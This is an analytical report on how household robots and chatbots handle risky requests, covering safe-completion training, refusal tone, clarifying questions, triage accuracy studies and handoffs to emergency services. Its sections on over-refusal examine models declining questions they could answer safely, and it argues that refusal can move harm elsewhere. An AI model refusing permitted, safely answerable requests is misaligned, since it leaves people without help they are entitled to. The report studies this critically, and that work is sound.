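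### Safe-completions

OpenAI has trained its models to give limited answers where they would once have refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that earlier training taught models to either comply in full or refuse outright, based on the user's request, which made their behaviour depend on phrasing. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, fully answered a technical question about igniting firework material from a distance, but refused a request for the same information that began "Tell me how to light".

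Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request, in two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between three kinds of reply: a direct answer, high-level guidance that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a scoring program rewards the better ones:

reward = helpfulness × safety

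The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's underlying goals through good alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. For example, with invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer earns 1.0 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1, and a safe partial answer 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer earns close to 0 however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns very little. Training that rewarded only a correct refusal would give the model no reason to prefer the partial answer.

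OpenAI tested the method in two ways. In a controlled experiment, two versions of a model similar to o4-mini differed only in their safety training. The other comparison was between two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in many other respects. Human reviewers, three to five for each comparison, judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which:

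| | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence for the method. Yuan and colleagues treat its two safety figures as equal, so its clear gain is in helpfulness. However, reviewers gave their lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers after safe-completion training. In automated grading on about 9,000 prompts, safety improved where the user's intent was unclear. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI was testing its own method, partly with its own grading models, though the outside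 reviewers agreed with the overall pattern.

The prompts concerned wrongdoing, sexual content, hate speech and private data, so they provide little evidence about questions on doses or wiring. The method's idea of a safe answer may not carry over either. Removing detail makes an answer safer when the concern is misuse, because a would-be bomber can do less with it, but missing detail can hurt someone repairing a switch. Someone who follows general advice such as "Turn off the power before you start" can still die if they switch off the wrong breaker. The safe version also tells them to test the wire with a voltage tester before touching it. A household robot's limited answer should therefore give full detail on the steps that remain safe even if the robot has misjudged the situation, and leave out the rest.

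Another option is to keep the refusal but add explanations and constructive alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards both without changing when it refuses. This may suit a robot better when one forbidden step carries all the danger, since the person hears a clear "no" to that step.

### How harsh a robot's "no" should sound

Jackson and colleagues studied tone using videos in which Pepper, a human-like robot, teaches two students the board game Battleship. While one student is out of the room, the other asks for a hint or asks the robot to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with either a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). The 58 participants, recruited online, watched all four combinations of request and response and rated the robot on scales from 0 to 100.

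Jackson and colleagues expected the best refusal to match the severity of the request, and the results broadly supported this. Participants found the rebuke far too harsh for the request for a hint, and there was weaker evidence that the question was too mild for the request involving the wallet. The robot became reliably less likeable only when it rebuked the request for a hint, so the researchers advise designers to err on the mild side.

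Someone who asks about a loose wire has done nothing wrong, so the refusal should not reproach them. Even Pepper's question, "Are you sure you should be doing that?", would be too much, because it implies the person is foolish. The robot can instead give a reason that concerns itself or the wire, such as "I can't see well enough to be sure." But a refusal so polite that the person mistakes it for permission has failed. Language models mostly avoid that mistake. Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals were explicit and none contained a hedge.

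### Asking a question first

A robot that would otherwise refuse may be able to answer after asking a clarifying question, since it may need only the strength printed on the bottle. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found in an online experiment with 180 people that clarifying questions can also change how carefully people check the answer they get.

Each participant used a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, and each decision came with three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant's reply followed those preferences. The other half got a reply straight away. Every participant got one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. The researchers had prepared the replies beforehand, so the questions could not make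 the assistant more accurate.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Among people who had answered questions, acceptance rose by 15 points for correct replies and 13 points for faulty ones, so they were hardly better at telling the two apart. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but did not report trusting the assistant more.

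Participants accepted 60% of replies when the fault was in the part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in the part the assistant had not asked about. In the smart-lock task, for example, someone who had said they would install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected this but delivered the lock a week after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or that a reply matching their stated preference looks carefully considered. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

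The parent with the syrup could make the same mistake. The robot asks the child's weight and gives a dose that fits it. Because the robot has asked a question, the parent doesn't think to mention the cold remedy the child took an hour ago, which also contains paracetamol. The most useful question about a dose is therefore the one that catches the most dangerous error, and the robot should also say what it has not checked.

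In the report's earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the changes in the table would lead people to accept 135 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. By these numbers alone, asking first does more good than harm unless accepting a wrong answer is more than about ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The ratio could well be higher than that when a child's liver is at risk, but not for a smart lock. The calculation leaves out the main benefit of asking, which is a more accurate answer. It also relies on choices about locks and trips, made on a screen with nothing at stake, to predict how people would respond to medical advice.

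A clarifying question can also imply consent. Briggs and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot that asked for clarification about an improper request, instead of rejecting it, had a bad influence on the person making the request and on bystanders. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a method for avoiding such unintended implications. The same could happen when a request isn't immoral. For example, "Do you mean the brown wire or the blue one?" suggests that touching either is fine. A robot that will refuse regardless of the answer should refuse without asking.

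### Refusing what it could safely answer

Over-refusal means declining a request that the robot could have answered safely. Researchers measure it with harmless questions that look harmful. XSTest, a benchmark by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 of these, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful ones for contrast. Both refusal rates matter, because a model could score perfectly on the harmless set by answering everything. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, works on the same principle with about 80,000 prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones.

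The figures from Li and colleagues are relevant to 2026 models, but they do not measure over-refusal because every prompt in the study had been flagged as unsafe. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of those in the specialised advice category, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. Across all categories, the share of requests that a model met at least in part ranged from 8% for a small Llama model to 38% for a version of Qwen3. How a robot treats a borderline medical question therefore depends heavily on which model its maker chose, unless the maker adds its own rules.

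Neither benchmark suits household robots very well. Both count refusals equally, although a robot that refuses to discuss a Python process is irritating and one that refuses to discuss heavy bleeding could let someone die. They also test for only one kind of mistake, refusing because a question contains alarming words. *Cannot or Should Not?* criticises existing taxonomies and test sets because they often cover only refusals of things a model *should not* do and omit things it *cannot* do. A household robot could score well on XSTest and still invent a dose for a syrup it has never come across. A better test would pair questions from the same emergency, such as how to stop a wound bleeding and how to stitch it with sewing thread, and weight each mistake by the injury it would probably cause.

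### What the refused person does next

The main argument against refusal is that it moves the harm somewhere else. It has four steps:

1. The problem is still there after the robot declines. The switch is still in pieces and the child still has a fever.
2. Many people will therefore act anyway.
3. They will act on a worse source than the robot, or on none.
4. So refusal ends overreliance on the robot without reducing injuries, and may add to them.

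The first step is nearly always true. The others depend on numbers. Suppose everyone who gets an answer follows it. Refusal then reduces the number of wrong actions only if:

share who act anyway < robot's error rate ÷ error rate of people acting without it

If the robot is wrong 10% of the time and unaided people are wrong 30% of the time, refusal helps only if fewer than a third of the people refused go ahead without the robot's help. If the robot's error rate falls to 2%, that limit drops to about one in fifteen. The case for refusing, like the case for blanket warnings, therefore weakens as the robot becomes more accurate.

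There is little evidence on how many people go ahead after a refusal. Wester and colleagues and *Let Them Down Easy!* measured perceptions of refusals, while Li and colleagues analysed only the models' output and noted that they did not test whether people try to negotiate. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusal in mental health support as unfolding over a conversation, but it does not show whether someone refused wiring instructions goes on to reconnect the wire.

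Among these experiments, only the one by Briggs and Scheutz, which Briggs and colleagues summarise, recorded what people did after a refusal. Participants told a small humanoid robot, controlled by a hidden operator, to knock over towers of coloured cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower when they came in. It knocked down the other towers when told to but protested about the red one, and showed signs of distress if the person insisted. After three repeated requests it gave in. When the robot protested while other towers remained, nearly everyone sent it to another one first. Many later tried the red tower again, but roughly a third to a half of the participants stopped before the robot gave in. Variants with a different robot, a non-humanoid robot and text instead of speech had similar effects.

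A robot's objection can change what people do, at least in a laboratory task involving a tower of cans. But the participants wanted the robot to knock the tower down and had nothing to lose by stopping, whereas someone with a feverish child does have something to lose. The robot also eventually gave in, and a household robot that did the same would teach people to keep asking.

For the third step, the medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some idea of how people manage alone. People without the AI tool were more accurate than people who saw its plain answers, but half of those answers were wrong. If right and wrong answers had the same effects as in the experiment, people with a tool that was right about three-quarters of the time would be as accurate as people without one, and taking away a more accurate tool would lower people's accuracy. Nobody in the experiment was refused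 an answer, though, and everyone had a browser open. A person in a dark hallway with a screwdriver probably has worse sources, although many will have another chatbot on their phone.

The argument's second step treats the number of people who go ahead as fixed, but the wording of the refusal may change it. A robot that says "a wrong guess could start a fire" is giving safety advice even as it refuses, unlike one that says only "I can't help with that". It is plausible that fewer people would act after a refusal that gives a reason, though none of the experiments above tested this. A manufacturer that counts only the injuries traceable to its robot's advice has a reason to neglect the difference, because injuries that follow a refusal are left out of the count and a flat refusal appears to work perfectly.

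### A bleeding wound and a loose wire

Defenders of refusal can reply that some mistakes are irreversible and some delays do almost no harm. When both are true, declining and sending the person to an expert is worth the inconvenience, even if a few people ignore the referral.

Delay is dangerous for someone who has cut their forearm on a broken window and is bleeding heavily. Almost everyone in that position will do something even if the robot refuses to give instructions, so refusal could help only if untrained people did better alone than with the robot. The first steps are short and well established: pressing firmly on the wound with a clean cloth and keeping the pressure on, or pressing on either side of the glass if any is stuck in it. The robot should give these steps without hedging while it contacts emergency services, because a refusal would do harm however it was worded.

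The loose wire in the light switch is closer to what defenders of refusal have in mind. The room can stay dark until an electrician comes, and a wrong connection may start a fire weeks later. The robot can't see inside the wall, and in an old house the colours may not show what each wire does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot would be wrong 15% of the time and the person alone 30%. Refusing to name the terminal then reduces wrong connections as long as fewer than half of people go ahead anyway, which seems achievable if the robot gives a clear reason and an electrician's number. The people who go ahead may be the ones who know what they are doing, which would strengthen the case for refusal, or the most reckless, which would weaken it.

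When a robot declines to give wiring instructions, adding safety advice can weaken the refusal. Telling the person to switch off the circuit and test the wire protects those who will carry on regardless, but it may persuade others that the job is now safe, even though neither step prevents an electrical fire. The robot can limit this effect by presenting safety steps as part of stopping work, telling the person to switch the circuit off, leave it off and put the cover back.

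The right response can change during either emergency. Once the bleeding has stopped, the injured person may ask whether they can skip the hospital. The robot should decline to judge and say why, because numb fingers could mean a cut nerve, it can't examine the hand, and a phone call to a clinic takes only minutes. If the person at the light switch says that it is buzzing and smells of burning, delay could be dangerous. The robot should tell them at once to cut the power at the breaker and, if they see smoke or flames, to get everyone out and call the fire service. A rule that made the robot refuse every question about wiring would also prevent it from giving these instructions.

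## Handing over to emergency services or a human expert

A robot that won't say which terminal a loose wire goes to can still suggest calling an electrician and leave the call to the person. In an emergency, the handoff has to reach someone within minutes, and the robot may have to make the call itself.

Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma is wheezing in his kitchen after using his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The robot must complete seven steps to hand him over, and each can fail.

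| Step | With the man in the kitchen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the emergency | Hear the wheeze, or learn about the inhaler | He only asks the robot to open a window |
| Judge the urgency | Choose between a doctor tomorrow and a hospital now | He can still speak in full sentences, which sounds reassuring |
| Choose whom to reach | Ring the emergency number | It rings his doctor's surgery, which is closed |
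| Get consent, or act without it | Ask whether it may call | He is embarrassed and says no, or can't answer |
| Make the connection | Dial the right number and get through | The home's internet is down |
| Pass on what it knows | Give the address, the symptoms and when they began | It reports a guess as a fact |
| Help until someone arrives | Keep him sitting upright and the line open | It stops once the call connects |

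### Noticing that something is wrong

A robot learns of an emergency from its sensors or from someone's description, and people leave things out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a preregistered randomized study, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked what kind of care each one called for. Some participants consulted a language model, and others used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers then read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave some of the information needed but not all of it, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could say.

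Someone in a psychiatric emergency may not describe a health problem. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, point out that a person in a manic episode may want to talk about a grand plan, and that recognizing the plan as a symptom usually requires knowing the person's history. A household robot might know some of that history because it hears the same person every day, and it might hear a wheeze that its owner never mentions. None of the triage tests below gave a model this kind of information.

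### Judging how urgent it is

Triage means sorting cases by how soon they need care. Undertriage, rating a case as less urgent than it is, can delay treatment that would have saved a life. Overtriage, rating a case as more urgent than it is, wastes time and money and may teach people to ignore the robot. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors, so a manufacturer needs to know the rate of each.

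Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers gave the models the full scenarios, then compared their answers with those of participants who had talked to the same models.

| | Models alone, average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
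| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right level of care no more often than people without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, a third of which were right, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. A robot that lists possible causes of the wheezing therefore leaves the man in the kitchen with the hardest part, choosing among them, and he would find one clear instruction easier to act on.

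The models also gave contradictory advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better alone. Whether people would do better with them is less certain, because accuracy was lost mainly through what people left out and what they did with the answers. Participants were also reading about invented symptoms on a screen, without pain or fear. Simulated patients are a poor substitute for human participants. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it chose the right level of care 57% of the time, well above the real participants. A manufacturer that tests its robot only on simulated users would overestimate how well it works with real people.

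The case of the man in the kitchen comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 as a health service for the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 short case descriptions and ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. The service had to pick one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it picked a level that was not urgent enough, always the 24-to-48-hour one. In 83 of 128 answers about non-urgent cases (65%), it picked a level that was too urgent, mostly by one step, but it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

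The 52% comes from only four descriptions of two illnesses, the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers undertriaged the patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that it recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will develop. It identified the warning sign in the asthma patient's blood results but dismissed it because he was still speaking in full sentences.

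Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute how much the 52% reveals. They could not use ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave the same cases to six other recent models and changed the format of the answer. On the four emergency descriptions, the undertriage rate was:

- 17% with the original prompt, which demanded a letter from A to D and forbade questions;
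- 50% when the models answered a message in a patient's own words with ordinary prose;
- 21% when the models answered that same message with a single letter.

All the prose answers scored as undertriage told the patient to see someone the same day. Judges counted that as "within 24 to 48 hours", although many of the answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the wheezing returned. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the prose answers made escalation depend on something the model did not yet know. A physician who checked some of the answers also disagreed with the original study's label for asthma and thought same-day care was appropriate. Doctors therefore disagree about the case of the man in the kitchen, and the 52% is a weak estimate of how often a robot would miss an emergency.

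Conditional advice suits a robot better than a chatbot, because the robot is still in the room if the condition is met. It can ask for the glucose reading, or come back in ten minutes to listen to the man's breathing. If he doesn't answer the second time, the robot should treat that as a reason to call for help, because the advice depended on him being well enough to report back.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found fewer missed emergencies and far more overtriage. They gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, each as one complete message from the patient or a relative. In 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots undertriaged the case, again always to the 24-to-48-hour level. Overtriage accounted for 763 of the 786 errors. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more.

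The chatbots nevertheless ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency, and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When the researchers moved those lines for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. The improvement carried over to reworded messages about the same cases, which is a weaker test than new cases. Stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding when to hand off. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so the earlier rule of handing off when confidence is low would have caught none of them.

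*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers respiratory questions put to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies of triage software.

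| Test | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health | 52% of emergencies | 65% of non-urgent cases |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the same four emergencies | 17% to 50%, by answer format | not possible for emergencies |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, psychiatric cases | 5.5% of emergencies | 54% of routine, 80% of intermediate and 48% of urgent cases |
| Respiratory questions, three chatbots | 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk answers | 5% to 7% of all answers |
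| Late-life depression, three chatbots | 10%, 16% and 22% of all answers | 8% to 11% of all answers |
| Review of triage software | 2% to 17% | 8% to 29% |

The rows have different denominators and standards, so they do not give a ranking of the systems. They do show that a robot maker cannot assume that even a recent model will have a low undertriage rate.

Relatives can also sway the judgment, and a robot in a family home will often hear them play down symptoms. When a case description mentioned family or friends who did so, ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases shifted 13% of the time, compared with 3% without such a remark. Just over half of the shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all shifted answers stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable.

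### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is an emergency, and the robot catches 95% of emergencies but also raises an alarm in 2% of other interactions. In 100,000 interactions, it would catch 95 of the 100 emergencies and raise 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 interactions. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about one in 22, would be real.

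| Emergencies | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 interactions | 2% | 1 in 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 1 in 211 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 12 |

One emergency per 1,000 interactions is probably too high a rate for most homes. A household that speaks to its robot 20 times a day has 7,300 interactions a year, which would mean about seven emergencies and 146 false alarms, or nearly three false alarms a week. Lowering the false alarm rate would greatly increase the share of alarms that are real, while raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change it.

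The psychiatric test suggests that false alarms would come mainly from cases that are urgent but not emergencies. The chatbots sent 48% of the cases that needed care within 24 to 48 hours straight to emergency assessment. For milder cases, at most about 40 of some 840 answers were wrong by two levels or more, so the chatbots sent no more than about 5% of those cases to emergency assessment. Most of what a household robot hears is about everyday matters such as laundry, and it should do much better there than on messages about mental illness. A manufacturer can measure whether the false-alarm rate stays below 2% before it lets the robot call emergency services.

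Devices already on sale have had the same problem. After Apple added crash detection to its phones in 2022, emergency dispatchers in American ski areas received automatic calls from skiers who had not had a serious accident. Those phones detected a sudden stop, which is a clearer signal than a robot has when it infers an emergency from conversation. The European Union's eCall system, required in new car models since 2018, has a narrower trigger. It calls the emergency number when the airbags go off, sends the car's location and opens a voice line so that the operator can ask what happened.

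An automatic alert can only shorten the time before somebody calls, not the time the ambulance takes to arrive. If the man in the kitchen lives with a partner who is at home, the robot saves perhaps a minute. If he lives alone and collapses at ten in the evening, it could save a whole night's wait. The nearest evidence is indirect. The review of triage software cites a study by Judson and others in which a triage tool reduced the time to appropriate care during a surge of COVID-19. That tool advised people who were awake and looking for help, whereas an automatic call would most help people who are unconscious and can't look for help.

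### Telling, offering and calling unasked

A robot that has recognized an emergency can tell the person to call for help, offer to call, or call without asking. Telling is the weakest option because the person still has to act. Judson and colleagues found that 53% of the patients whom the tool they studied rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, or may have found care elsewhere, so at most 53% ignored good advice. Bean and colleagues also saw participants fail to follow correct recommendations.

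The detector from the previous example helps to compare the options. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people in a real emergency call when the robot tells them to, that 85% accept when it offers to call, and that people turn down every offer they do not need. Under a combined rule, the robot would offer first and call if nobody replies. Suppose also that, of the 14 people in an emergency who do not accept the offer, nine cannot answer and five refuse, and that nobody answers in 2% of the false alarms, perhaps because the person has left the room.

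| What the robot does after an alarm | Calls for the 100 real emergencies | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call | 67 | 0 |
| Offers to call | 81 | 0 |
| Calls unasked | 95 | 1,998 |
| Offers, and calls if nobody replies | 90 | 40 |

Calling without asking reaches 14 more people than offering to call, but makes about 140 false calls for each of them. The combined rule reaches nine of those 14 people with only 40 false calls. Smartwatches that detect falls work similarly, asking whether the wearer is all right and calling for help if they get no response. A robot can ask aloud, wait, move closer and ask again. How long it should wait depends on the danger, so thirty seconds is reasonable after a fall but too long if the kitchen is on fire.

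The remaining five people refused. An adult who understands the danger may decline an ambulance, and the owner will soon switch off a robot that overrides a clear "no". But a small child cannot decline on their own behalf, a confused person may not understand the question, and a gas leak also threatens the neighbours. The household can decide how to handle many of these cases when it sets up the robot, for instance by having it ring a named relative if the owner refuses an ambulance but sounds confused.

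Calls made without asking can also do harm. In some places, an emergency call about someone's mental state may bring the police. Someone who lives with a violent partner may be in more danger if the robot announces aloud that it is calling for help. A person who expects the robot to report them may stop telling it things, and it would then detect fewer emergencies. The table doesn't include these harms, and the people harmed may have had good reasons to refuse.

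### Reaching the right person and telling them the right things

Most safety questions are not emergencies, so the robot also has to choose between experts. If someone has swallowed a cleaning product, the right contact is a poison centre if they are awake and breathing normally, and the emergency number if they are not. A pharmacist can answer the parent's question about the syrup. The manufacturer can keep a short, fixed list of these contacts with their opening hours, since a referral to a closed office helps no more than a refusal.

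The number should come from that list, not from the language model. In one conversation in the study by Bean and colleagues, a model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number, then recommended "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. The robot's country is known, so ordinary software can look up the right number without inventing one. The robot also needs a way to call when the home's internet fails, such as its own mobile connection, because a power cut or fire could cut off the internet just when someone needs help.

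When a dispatcher answers, the robot has facts that a frightened person may forget, such as the exact address, when the wheezing began and the name on the inhaler. "He has used his inhaler four times since nine o'clock and he is still wheezing" is an observation if the robot saw or heard it, but "He's having a moderate asthma flare" is the robot's own judgment, and close to the phrase ChatGPT Health used when it undertriaged the case. A dispatcher who hears the judgment first might send help more slowly. The robot should give the observations, say which came from the man and which from its own sensors, and put him on the line if he can speak.

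After connecting the man to the dispatcher, the robot can still help by repeating the dispatcher's instructions, unlocking the front door, or telling him that the ambulance is on its way. If its own advice differs from the dispatcher's, it should drop its own, because conflicting instructions would be worse for someone who is short of breath than either set alone.

### The operator behind a home robot

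Some home humanoid robots already offer help from a remote human. The NESS (2025), a science blog, quotes 1X's website as saying that its NEO robot works by itself by default and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. The expert controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the owner schedules a session with a remote operator, then lets the operator in by voice or through an app. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers its movements with a virtual reality headset. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. The operator can also hear through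 the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

None of these accounts mentions medical training, an emergency line or safety advice. The sessions are for chores, and the features that make them acceptable would hinder an emergency handoff. The owner has to book a session, so no operator is waiting when the man in the kitchen starts to wheeze. An operator who sees a blurred figure may be unable to tell whether his lips have turned blue. If the owner has barred the robot from the bathroom for privacy, it cannot find them after a fall there.

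The word "Expert" adds another risk. 1X's operators are experts at moving the robot, but a person who hears a human voice from it, or knows that a human is steering it, may assume that the operator has also checked the advice. They would then trust a wrong answer about limescale remover more than if it had come from software. The operator could prevent this by saying at the start of the session what they can and cannot help with.

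Continuous supervision would remove the delay. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes Tau Robotics' $30-an-hour cleaning service in San Francisco. Remote technicians watch the robots through virtual reality goggles, step in when one gets stuck, and can make it lie down if something goes wrong. This protects people from the robot but does not enable the technicians to judge an injury. Tau's chief executive also expects to phase the technicians out around 2028 or 2029.

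A manufacturer would need a sizeable staff to have humans screen alarms. At 146 false alarms per home each year, 10,000 homes would produce about 4,000 a day. If each took five minutes, the manufacturer would need about 14 operators on duty at all times, before any allowance for busy periods, and they would spend nearly all their time on people who were fine. Cutting false alarms by 90% would cut the staff needed by about 90%, so money spent on a better detector may achieve more than money spent on operators.

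Screening would also give a stranger access to a home's camera and microphone at times the owner did not choose. To prevent this, the present design uses scheduled sessions and requires explicit permission. One compromise is to send the operator a few seconds of sound or a short text summary first, and video only if the person agrees or fails to respond.

Remote operators may remain for some time. A product liability lawyer, writing on Mondaq in 2026, says without giving a source that humans assist with 30% to 40% of NEO's work, and asks whether buyers receive adequate warning. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* that teleoperation "will never disappear", though he is referring to uses such as attending meetings through the robot or repairing equipment in remote places.

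### Crisis lines as a test case

Chatbots that refer people with suicidal thoughts to crisis lines are the closest existing parallel to a robot's handoff, but their referrals are unreliable. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the chatbot 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 versions, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14. It appeared more reliably for a person who had no particular method in mind than for people who did. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk.

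In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in eight and Doubao in four. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested recommended immediate assessment in 94% of psychiatric emergencies, which suggests that recognizing danger is easier than responding to it fully. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so the comparison is rough.

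These studies measured whether the banner appeared, whether the answer was complete or whether the level of urgency was right, but none tracked whether anyone contacted a helpline. For a referral to help, the person also has to notice it, make contact, get an answer and benefit from the conversation. A robot could handle making contact by offering to place the call, and could stay while the person talks. More people would plausibly speak to someone that way than after seeing a number on a screen, but this needs a trial, ideally one that counts completed calls and checks on people some weeks later.

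California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both laws cover chatbots built to sustain a relationship with the user, so a robot sold purely for housework may fall outside them.

### "It would have called if it were serious"

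If a robot can call for help, people may overtrust it to notice emergencies instead of overtrusting its advice. The man in the kitchen might reason that his wheezing can't be dangerous, because the robot has heard it all evening and done nothing. His sister might stop ringing him at night. Nobody has tested whether a handoff feature has this effect. But a robot that watches for emergencies will have very many uneventful days, and the imaginary cat owners described at the start of the report checked on their robot less and less as such days went by.

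The effect on safety depends on what people give up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot catches 95% of falls in the rooms it can enter, but a third of falls happen in a bathroom it may not enter. Suppose also that a daily phone call from a relative catches 60% of falls in time, whichever room they happen in.

| Who is watching | Falls caught in time |
|---|---|
| Relative only | 60% |
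| Robot only | 63% |
| Both | 85% |

If the relative keeps calling, the robot raises the figure from 60% to 85%. If the relative stops because the robot is there, nearly all of that gain disappears. The family would probably not notice, because the robot would still catch 95% of the falls they knew it could see.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that users cannot learn when to rely on the crisis banner because it appears unpredictably. Robot makers can make automatic emergency calls easier to predict by tying them to a few triggers that a household can remember, such as a fall with no reply within 30 seconds or a smoke alarm. During an incident, the robot can also say whether it has called for help. Saying "I have not called anyone. Do you want me to?" takes three seconds and corrects the false belief that help is already on the way.

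## When to speak, how often, and how much to slow the person down

Most of the experiments so far tested a safeguard once or a few times in one sitting. A household robot would use its safeguards every day for years, so its timing and how often it repeats itself may matter as much as its wording.

### An apology at the moment of choice

The clearest evidence on timing comes from *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, in which Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested when a robot should apologise for a mistake. Paid online workers moved through a virtual 3D office, where a robot led each of them to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. Participants then read that a fire alarm had gone off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while ordinary signs led to a marked exit about as far away. Among participants the robot had led directly,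 71% followed it, compared with 24% of those it had taken on the detour.

Six more groups took the detour and then saw a speech bubble above the robot. The table compares each group with the people who took the detour but saw no bubble.

| Speech bubble | When it appeared | Did significantly more people follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | On reaching the meeting room | No |
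| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | On reaching the meeting room | No |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | During the emergency | Yes |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer." | During the emergency | Yes |
| Empty | During the emergency | No |

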